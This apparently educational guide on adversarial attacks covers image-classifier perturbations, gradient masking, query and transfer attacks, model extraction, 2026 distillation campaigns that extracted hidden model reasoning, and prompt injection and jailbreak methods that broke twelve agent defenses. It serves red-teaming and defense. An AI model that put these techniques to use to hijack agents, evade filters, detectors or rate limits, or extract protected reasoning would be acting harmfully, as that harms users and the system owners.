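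In the laboratory, a classifier of American signs labeled the stickered stop sign a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 combinations of distance and angle. The researchers then filmed the sign from a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 mph, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, gave the wrong label the researchers had chosen in 80% of the laboratory positions and 87.5% of the sampled frames. The researchers counted a success only if the classifier labeled a clean sign correctly under the same conditions, so that ordinary mistakes would not inflate the result.

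The test still made the attacker's job easier than it would be on the road. The researchers cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. When the crops were partly random, the first classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer 70% of the time and misread the sign in some way 90% of the time. For the second classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%. A self-driving car also has to find the sign in the scene before classifying it, and other researchers had reported that earlier versions of the stickers failed against the detectors that do this. Eykholt and colleagues later adapted their method to fool a detector. A red team testing a car should attack the complete system, including the detector and the way the system combines frames.

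### Defenses that hide gradients

Some published defenses hide the gradient without making the model robust. Defensive distillation, an early example, trains a second network to imitate the probabilities that a first one produces. It appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner explained that the standard attacks failed because the second network's logits were very large. They scaled the logits down, made two other small changes, and succeeded on 96.4% of images. Their later attack, which works on the logits directly, reached 100%.

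The three-input classifier has the same problem if its owner rounds every input to one decimal place before calculating the score. A very small change to an input then usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never changes the input. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0.7) still gets the answer "no", because rounding leaves it unchanged. The attacker can find it by applying the rounding when calculating the score but ignoring it when calculating the gradient, which then consists of the original weights.

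This trick is one of three that Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner describe in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Of the seven defenses they circumvented, out of nine, six fell completely and one partially, all within the limits on perturbations that each defense's designers had set:

| How the defense hides the gradient | How the attacker recovers it | Accuracy before and after the new attack |
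|---|---|---|
| Rounding or another abrupt operation makes it zero or wrong | Use a smooth substitute when calculating the gradient | Encoding pixels in steps, with adversarial training: 80% → 30% |
| Random changes to the input or network make it noisy | Average it over many random draws | Random resizing and padding: 32.8% → 0% |
| A long chain of calculations makes it vanish or explode | Optimize a different variable that avoids the chain, or use a smooth substitute | "Purifying" images with a second network: 46% → 9% |

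The first defense did worse than adversarial training alone would have, because its developers had trained it against a weak attack. The second defense's developers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Attacks only partly broke the seventh defense, which kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits.

### Checks and standard attack suites

The same paper lists five signs that something is wrong with a gradient attack:

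- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- The attack fails on some inputs even with no limit on the perturbation.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- Raising ε does not raise the success rate.

The third sign is easy to check. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform gray square, which no classifier can recognize. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy at a per-pixel limit of 0.7, so the attack in that paper must have been weak.

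Passing all five checks does not prove that a defense is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, even though some defenses hide their gradients without showing the signs. The paper focuses on defenses that inject random noise into the network.

Testers now usually run several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a typical example, evaluates a defense with the one-step method, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a Carlini-Wagner attack, and AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and needs no manual tuning. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank defended models. Before the main attacks, *Auto-ART* (2026) adds automatic checks, including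 one for a suspicious gap between white-box and black-box results.

A fixed suite of attacks makes results comparable and catches many careless claims of robustness. But a new defense can happen to defeat those particular attacks, so the red team still has to write an adaptive attack for any unusual defense. It should count an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it. If two attacks each break a different half of the images, the model's robust accuracy is 0%, although either attack alone would suggest 50%.

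### Adversarial training

The defense that has held up best is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while training it and teach it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested optimizations:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, and the outer part is ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues had used the one-step method for the inner part, which cut their digit classifier's error rate on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that when the perturbation limit is large, a network trained this way learns to handle only the narrow set of inputs that the one-step attack produces and remains defenseless against PGD. They used PGD for the inner part instead. They also used larger networks, because small ones sometimes learned to give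 the same answer for every input.

Their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures in ten classes, also show how much the choice of test matters. With ε at 8 levels, the same trained model scored:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner objective, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD on a separately trained copy, transferred | 64.2% |
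| PGD on an ordinary, undefended copy, transferred | 86.0% |

The attack succeeds on more than half of the images when the attacker has the weights, but someone who ran only the last test would conclude that it has almost no effect. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined this defense too and could not get its accuracy below the claimed figure.

The best result since then is much higher but still far from safe. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analyzed 186 defended models from RobustBench, published up to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model still classifies 75.28% of test images correctly under AutoAttack at the same limit, so an attacker with the weights can defeat it on about a quarter of the images. On ImageNet, with a limit of only 4 levels, the models average 46.69%.

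Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The best defended CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. Bunzel finds an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet when defended models are compared with undefended ones of the same or a similar architecture. An owner who has few attackers and many ordinary users might reasonably decide that the lost accuracy outweighs the added protection. Adversarial training may also make model inversion easier, and training against one kind of perturbation gives only limited protection against others.

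### Certified defenses

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. The three-input classifier has a certificate for the original input, because the answer stays "yes" for any ε below 0.057. Calculating such a limit exactly for a large neural network is usually too slow.

Randomized smoothing avoids this calculation. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small perturbation barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certification does not yet make a model secure, gives the guaranteed distance as:

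r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the share of copies that get the winning answer, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 90% and p₂ is 10%, then r = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

This is a straight-line distance. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each number can change by only about 3 levels. In a color image 224 pixels square, each can change by less than half a level. Certified accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee, falls quickly as the distance grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists an earlier method that certifies 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 0.5 but only 29.2% at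 3.0, with distance measured as the sum of all the changes.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes it as the leading form of certification because it works on large networks of any architecture, but reports that it usually needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input. The Laplace-bridged method is nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing. *LipNeXt* (2026) instead builds networks of up to billions of parameters whose output provably cannot change too quickly as the input changes. Its guarantees are absolute, whereas smoothing can wrongly certify an input, typically less than 0.1% of the time.

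A red team should check that a certificate covers the attack the owner is worried about. A sticker that changes only 100 numbers in an image, each by half its range, moves the image a straight-line distance of 5, far beyond the 0.64 in the example.

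## Finding a perturbed input through queries or a copied model

Attackers who can't see a model's weights can still find harmful changes to an input. If the system returns scores, they can make small changes and measure how the scores change. If it returns only labels, they can search for the point where the label flips. They can also build the attack on a surrogate model and send the target only the finished input. With enough queries, they may be able to copy the target and attack the copy.

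### Estimating the gradient from scores

Suppose the three-input classifier from the previous section, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a bias of −1, returns its score but keeps its weights secret. The input (0.6, 0.4, 0.8) scores 0.2. Raising the first number by 0.01 gives a score of 0.22, and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.18. The attacker divides the difference between the scores, 0.04, by the distance between the two inputs, 0.02, and gets 2, which is the first weight. For any model that returns a score s, the estimate for input number i is:

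gᵢ ≈ (s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here h is a small step and eᵢ is a change of 1 to input i alone. Six queries give the whole gradient of the three-input classifier, and the attacker can then proceed as if they had the weights.

A color image 224 pixels square has 150,528 input values, so finding the gradient at a single point by measuring each value twice takes 301,056 queries. PGD uses a new gradient at every step, so 20 steps would take about six million queries.

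Attackers reduce the cost by changing many inputs at once. They pick a random direction u, for example by flipping a coin to decide whether each input goes up or down, and send one query on each side of the original:

g ≈ average over u of [(s(x + h·u) − s(x − h·u)) / 2h] · u

Averaging over a limited number of directions gives a noisy estimate, but the attacker doesn't need an accurate one, because any step that lowers the correct answer's score helps. Attackers can also change all the pixels in a tile together. With tiles 8 pixels square, the image has only 2,352 values to measure, and measuring each one twice takes 4,704 queries.

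*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which every color value rises or falls by the full limit ε. It then picks a square at random, pushes each of its colors up or down to the limit, and queries the model. The attack keeps the change only if it reduces the correct answer's lead over the runner-up, then tries another square. The squares start about 50 pixels wide and get smaller as the search goes on.

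Many image networks analyze an image in small patches, so a solid square of changed pixels affects them more than the same number of scattered pixels. On one network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 401 with scattered, independently changed pixels.

The researchers compared their attack with several others on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of about 13 levels per color value and 10,000 queries per image. The gradient-estimation method in this table is called Bandits:

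| Network | Gradient estimation: average queries | Gradient estimation: failures | Square Attack: average queries | Square Attack: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 957 | 3.4% | 197 | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 727 | 1.4% | 73 | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 394 | 2.0% | 31 | 0.0% |

The averages leave out the queries used in failed attacks. On VGG-16, the opening stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. None of the three networks had any defense.

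Square Attack is also the gradient-free member of the AutoAttack suite, where it helps detect defenses that hide their gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried it on a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ attacks. When they limited the straight-line distance to 2.0 instead, PGD with 100 random starts reduced the classifier's accuracy to 59.8%, while Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%.

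The owner of a system can respond by rounding the scores. If a service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, a change to the input that moves the probability by 0.001 will usually not alter the score the attacker sees. Attackers can then make larger changes, and Square Attack already makes almost every change as large as the perturbation limit allows. If the owner removes the scores, attackers can switch to a method that needs only labels.

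### Following the boundary with labels only

Suppose the three-input classifier returns only "yes" or "no". The attacker finds any input that gets "no", such as (0, 1, 0), then tests the midpoint between it and the original. The midpoint also gets "no", so the label must change somewhere in the half nearer the original. The attacker tests the middle of that half and keeps halving the stretch that contains the boundary. After ten halvings, that stretch is 1/1,024 of its original length.

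This search ends near (0.545, 0.455, 0.727), at a straight-line distance of about 0.106 from the original. The smallest change that reaches the boundary has length 0.087, so the attacker can still find a closer point by moving along the boundary.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, turn this idea into a complete attack. It starts with an image that the model gets wrong, usually the original mixed with enough noise to change its label. It then repeats three steps:

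1. Search by halving along the line between the current image and the original, and stop just on the wrong-label side of the boundary.
2. Send about 100 copies with small random changes (more in later rounds). Add up the changes that keep the wrong label and subtract those that bring back the correct one. The total points roughly along the gradient, away from the boundary.
3. Take a step in that direction. If the correct label returns, halve the step until it doesn't.

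For the three-input classifier, the total in the second step settles near the proportions −2, 1 and −0.5, which are the classifier's weights with their signs reversed. The next search then ends closer to the original input.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, among other collections. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per image, it fooled the model on about 70% of the images without changing any color value by more than 8 levels. Boundary Attack, an earlier label-only method, needed 20,000 queries to do as well. On ImageNet, 1,000 queries were enough for about half of the images, with changes of up to 16 levels. Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, needed an average of 73 queries on the same type of network, under a tighter limit, and almost never failed. Hiding the scores therefore greatly increased the number of queries needed but did not prevent the attack.

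With more queries, an attacker can make the change to an image less visible. On ImageNet, the median straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images fell from 9.75 after 1,000 queries to 0.84 after 20,000. If the change is spread evenly, each color value shifts by about half a level instead of about 6. Forcing one particular wrong answer is harder. The median distance for those attacks was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries, and they did not match white-box attacks within the experiment's limit of 25,000 queries.

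### Rate limits and detection of similar queries

A rate limit caps the number of queries a customer can send in a given time. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, the 301,056 queries for a single full gradient would take nearly three hours, but HopSkipJump's first 1,000 queries would take 33 seconds. Owners who set a limit should compare it with the number of queries that the most efficient attack they know about requires.

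The paper also suggests that a service could treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud. HopSkipJump would be easy to spot this way, because every round sends at least 100 nearly identical images. To avoid detection, attackers can spread the queries over many accounts and several days, or mix them with ordinary traffic. They can also use a surrogate's gradient to choose promising directions, which reduces the number of queries. A red team should test the detector against these evasions and report how many queries it sent before the first alarm.

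Some owners add randomness to their models, so the same image can get different labels. A wrong label can send the halving search into the wrong half of the line. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to models with random outputs, so testers should not assume randomness will stop a label-only attack.

### Attacks that transfer from a surrogate

In a pure transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example entirely on a surrogate model and sends nothing to the target until the example is finished, so rate limits and detectors of similar queries can't interfere with building it.

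The attack works when the change that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) describes this as alignment between the two gradients. Suppose the attacker's surrogate for the three-input classifier has weights (1.5, −0.5, 1). These weights have the right signs despite being the wrong sizes, so the sign method with ε = 0.1 produces (0.5, 0.5, 0.7), which the target also classifies as "no". If the surrogate's second weight were +0.5, the attacker would lower the second input instead of raising it, producing (0.5, 0.3, 0.7). The target would score this input at 0.05 and still classify it as "yes".

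Attackers don't know which of a surrogate's signs are wrong, so they often attack several surrogates at once. A change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) uses altered images to make AI agents ignore price constraints. Against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, images built on one open model succeeded 13% of the time, and images built on another succeeded 16% of the time. Images built on both succeeded 41% of the time, and adding more models raised this only to 45%.

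The surrogate should resemble the target in the part that the attack exploits. Models that take both images and text usually have an encoder that turns the image into numbers and a language model that processes them. In tests on captioning images and answering questions about them, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that transfer depended mainly on the encoder. Attacks transferred well within a family of encoders and poorly between families, even when the targets had the same language model.

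*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* reports a preliminary test in which the attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP, a widely used open encoder, and between 39% and 52% of the time on three others. A company that builds its product on a public encoder therefore gives attackers a good surrogate. Switching to a private encoder should help, but attackers can respond by using more types of encoder as surrogates.

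The surrogate can be a different product from the target. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) studied AI systems that review scientific papers. It altered the figures in papers to fool one open model, and the altered figures consistently raised the scores given by other models of about the same size. An author with a good graphics card could do this without querying the AI reviewer.

Reported success rates for transfer attacks depend on which surrogate the researchers choose and how they define success. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the usual test, with one undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate, can overestimate how well an attack transfers. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) tests images on commercial models with a yes-or-no question and counts "no" as a success. Because an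 image might fool a model only when the question is that narrow, the paper adds an open-ended test.

Commercial models also change without notice. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which reports attacks on leading models and their image-moderation filters, advises keeping records that include the model version, settings and raw answers. It also says its success rates do not show that every other model is equally vulnerable.

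Developers can defend against transfer attacks by training on adversarial examples from several other models, which Chen and colleagues cite as a weakness of these attacks. The defense works against examples prepared in advance on fixed models, but an attacker can still query the defended system or use a surrogate with similar training. In CIFAR-10 tests by Mądry and colleagues, such a surrogate worked much better than an ordinary one.

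### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction can give the attacker a much better surrogate. Suppose the three-input classifier returns the probability of "yes", p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score. The attacker can reverse the calculation with s = ln(p/(1 − p)). Four queries then reveal every parameter:

| Query | Probability returned | Score | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | Bias = −1 |
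| (1, 0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | First weight = 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | Second weight = −2 − (−1) = −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | Third weight = −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5 |

The table shows the probabilities to three decimal places. With the unrounded values, an attacker can copy the model exactly and then calculate a gradient attack without sending another query.

Rounding the returned probabilities does little to stop this. With two decimal places, the attacker recovers weights of about (1.99, −1.00, 0.51). With one, the attacker gets (1.69, −1.35, 0.44), which is a poor copy, but all three signs are correct, so the sign method still makes the same changes to the input. If the service returns only labels, the attacker can recover approximate weights with a line search like Lowd and Meek's, though this takes more queries.

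In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of calculation to copy models from Amazon's and BigML's online machine-learning services. Wang and Luan's survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites that work to show that a stolen copy can lead to further attacks, including model inversion.

A large neural network has too many parameters and too complicated a structure to copy by solving four equations, but attackers can still recover parts of it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) copied the final layer of two OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the exact width of that layer in GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that copying the whole layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

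The attack exploits the final layer of a language model, which turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Ada's list has 1,024 numbers, so every set of word scores is a combination of the same 1,024 patterns, however large the vocabulary is. An attacker who collects more than 1,024 sets of scores can count the patterns and reconstruct the layer, apart from some ambiguity in how to write it down. The attack doesn't reveal the earlier layers, which hold most of the model.

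*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists the other parts that researchers had stolen by then, such as prompts and the decoding algorithm, which chooses each word from the scores. None of these is a complete copy of a large language model.

### Distillation campaigns in 2026

Attackers can copy a model's abilities without its exact weights. In distillation, developers train a "student" model to imitate the answers of a "teacher". AI companies routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor can also do it with answers collected without permission. An attacker can then use the student as a surrogate for the teacher when searching for perturbed inputs, although the companies in the 2026 cases appear to have wanted a better product.

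In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them:

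| Company | Exchanges (at least) | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies, including five of the seven that Anthropic accuses. The evidence varies by case. OpenAI linked Moonshot to parts of a campaign that OpenAI had disrupted, but it offered no hard evidence for the link, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

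Several campaigns tried to obtain the models' reasoning, the text a model writes while working toward its final answer. Developers often hide or summarize this reasoning, partly because it makes good training data. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes one OpenAI experiment in which student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries.

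Claude returned a coded reference instead of its full reasoning, so that the service could look up the reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar case, in which the attackers manipulated the model into reproducing encrypted content without breaking the encryption.

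### How distillers get around defenses

Per-account rate limits do little against campaigns of this size. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That averages fewer than 860 exchanges per account, or about one every 100 seconds. A busy programmer's coding agent could easily exceed that rate. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another.

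Defenders therefore have to look for patterns across accounts. In its February report, Anthropic said it looked for repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Attackers can hide these patterns in several ways. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Moonshot forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, so many of its queries were genuine. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and a buyer of such records doesn't have to send any queries.

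Attackers also test the defenses. One company, which Anthropic does not name, sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, distillers switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them, and check the quality of the answers in case the provider has tampered with them.

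Newer defenses are meant to make the stolen answers less useful. Anthropic and OpenAI now prevent customers from getting a model to reveal its reasoning by editing the messages that came before it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. According to O'Shei, attempts to extract protected reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra.

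The OpenAI figure measures resistance to the attacks in its own test set. Even if the same rate held for new techniques, someone who tried 12,000 of them would expect about 24 to succeed, and could then repeat the ones that worked reliably. A red team testing these defenses should be allowed to search the same way, with many accounts and time to adapt.

The defenses can also harm honest customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. At a million legitimate requests a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 mistakes. The article also reports that customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that the system blocks. O’Shei objects that hidden reasoning makes it harder for users to notice when an AI agent has stopped following instructions.

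## Attacking language models and agents with text

Attackers can't make the kind of faint changes to text that fool image classifiers. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and an attacker can only add, remove or replace whole tokens. Replacing a single token, such as "send" with "delete", can change the meaning, and anyone who reads the text can see the change. The perturbation limit ε therefore has no natural equivalent for text. Attackers often don't need to hide their changes, because no person reads the text before the model does.

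Attacks can also do more harm than causing a wrong label, since they may get a language model to explain how to make a weapon. An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools such as a browser or an email account, so an attack may cause it to take a harmful action itself. For example, the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser can click and type just as its user would, according to the company's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

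### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's rules, for instance to obtain those weapon instructions. In a prompt injection, a third party's text makes the system act against its user. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarize their email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's private files to a stranger. If the agent does so, the user may never find out.

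Injections work because the model receives the user's request and an email together as text. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents a method for testing agents, reports that models still fail to separate instructions from data.

Testers need different setups for jailbreaks and prompt injections. For a jailbreak, they write the user's messages, read the replies and can continue the conversation. For an injection, they control only part of what the agent reads, such as one email or web page, and check what the agent does.

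### Four ways to search for an attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains that most attacks on language models repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores the results, selects the best texts and uses them to propose better ones. The paper describes four ways to do this.

Gradient-guided search needs the model's weights. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the attacker can calculate a gradient for those numbers as they would for pixels. But following the gradient usually leads to numbers that don't match any token, so the attacker has to pick real tokens nearby and run the model to see which ones help. One well-known version uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize about 20 tokens.

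An attacker can use reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write attacks. Each successful attack earns a reward, and training adjusts the second model's weights to make similar text more likely. This can work when the attacker sees only the target's answers, but in several tests Nasr and colleagues also used the probabilities that the target gave to the answer they wanted, which requires score access.

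Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate texts and uses a language model to write variations on the promising ones. It needs the target's answers but not its gradients. In the version Nasr and colleagues used, another model graded each result from 1 to 10. The grades let the search distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts, which a record of only successes and failures would not have done.

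Human testers need only a way to submit text and see the result. They can use knowledge of the situation that an automated method lacks, but they are expensive and vary in skill.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used these methods to test 12 published defenses. They allowed for three levels of access: white-box access, score access, and access to the generated text alone. For each defense, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They broke most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported success rates near zero:

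| Type of defense | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Adds markers, repeated requests or extra instructions to the text the model reads | Above 95% |
| Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering: Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to screen text | 90% to 94%, but 71% for PIGuard |
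| Secret knowledge: MELON, Data Sentinel | Runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 95% for MELON; above 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task for Data Sentinel |

The figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't rank the defenses.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching show most clearly how fixed tests mislead. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay more attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model does not lose track of it. Nasr and colleagues tried both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks that comes with a fixed attack template. The fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time. They then ran an evolutionary search with up to 800 queries per scenario, and reported success above 95% against both defenses. The detailed results depend on the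 model:

| Model | No defense: fixed → adaptive | Spotlighting: fixed → adaptive | Prompt Sandwiching: fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

The 1% comes from a model that its developers had already trained to resist injections, so little of the result is due to Spotlighting. GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the "above 95%" claim. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search would break it too, but they did not run one. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so a red team that used only that attack would have reported a perfect score for a model that fails in three-quarters of the scenarios when undefended.

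More than 500 people also attacked some of these systems in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. The competitors and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the humans because it compares the best result from a crowd with one run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

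The filters also made the agents less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks with no defense, but 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

The study left out agents that plan all their steps before reading any untrusted text. In most of the study's scenarios, an injection could not have changed such a plan, so the attack would have failed. These agents can do fewer kinds of work, because many tasks require reading a document before deciding what to do next. The study is strong evidence against relying on a model or a filter to recognize malicious text, but it did not test designs that prevent such text from determining the agent's actions.

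### Why the weights help less than with images

Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend the other three methods. A small change in wording can change a model's behavior greatly and unpredictably, so the gradient is a poor predictor of a new token's effect.

Their experiments don't measure the difference well, because they ran a gradient attack against only one defense, RPO. It succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. Gradient attacks on text can clearly work. *AutoPI* cites a study in which white-box adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight agent defenses tested. But methods that need no gradients broke most of the 12 defenses, so lacking the weights hurts a red team less with text than with images.

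Knowing how a defense works can still help an attacker a lot. The defense MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON attributes it to the untrusted text. Without a description of this check, the search succeeded 76% of the time against one model. With a full description, it found text that triggered the harmful action only in the run with the user's actual request, and success rose to 95%. An owner who cannot share the weights should at least tell the testers which defenses are in place and let them see the filter's scores.

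### How much effort to allow the attacker

Real attackers have limited time and money, so success rates that assume almost unlimited effort may exaggerate the danger. Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether each defense works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power. They accept that a defense can rely on an attack needing too much computation, as encryption does, but only if the amount needed is beyond current technology. A defense that can be broken by running a cluster of graphics processors for 24 hours does not meet that standard.

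That standard is right for a claim that a defense is secure, but an owner may reasonably want one that only slows attacks. The results suggest that most of these defenses didn't even slow them. When the search succeeded, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense.

The attackers' assumed knowledge is harder to justify as realistic. Someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger usually doesn't see how the stranger's agent responds. *Learning to Inject* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker on whether the agent carried out the injected action and whether it also finished the user's task. The paper acknowledges that knowing whether the user's task was finished is a stronger assumption, realistic mainly when attackers practice in their own environment or developers test their own systems.

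Practicing on a simulation can be enough to prepare a successful attack on a live agent. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attack on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, received a description of the system and practiced on a simulation. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth more than $100 to sell at that price, and canceling another customer's order. An outsider would have had to build the simulation without the owner's help, but if a company sells the same agent to many customers, an attacker can buy one to practice on.

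### Attacker models trained in 2026

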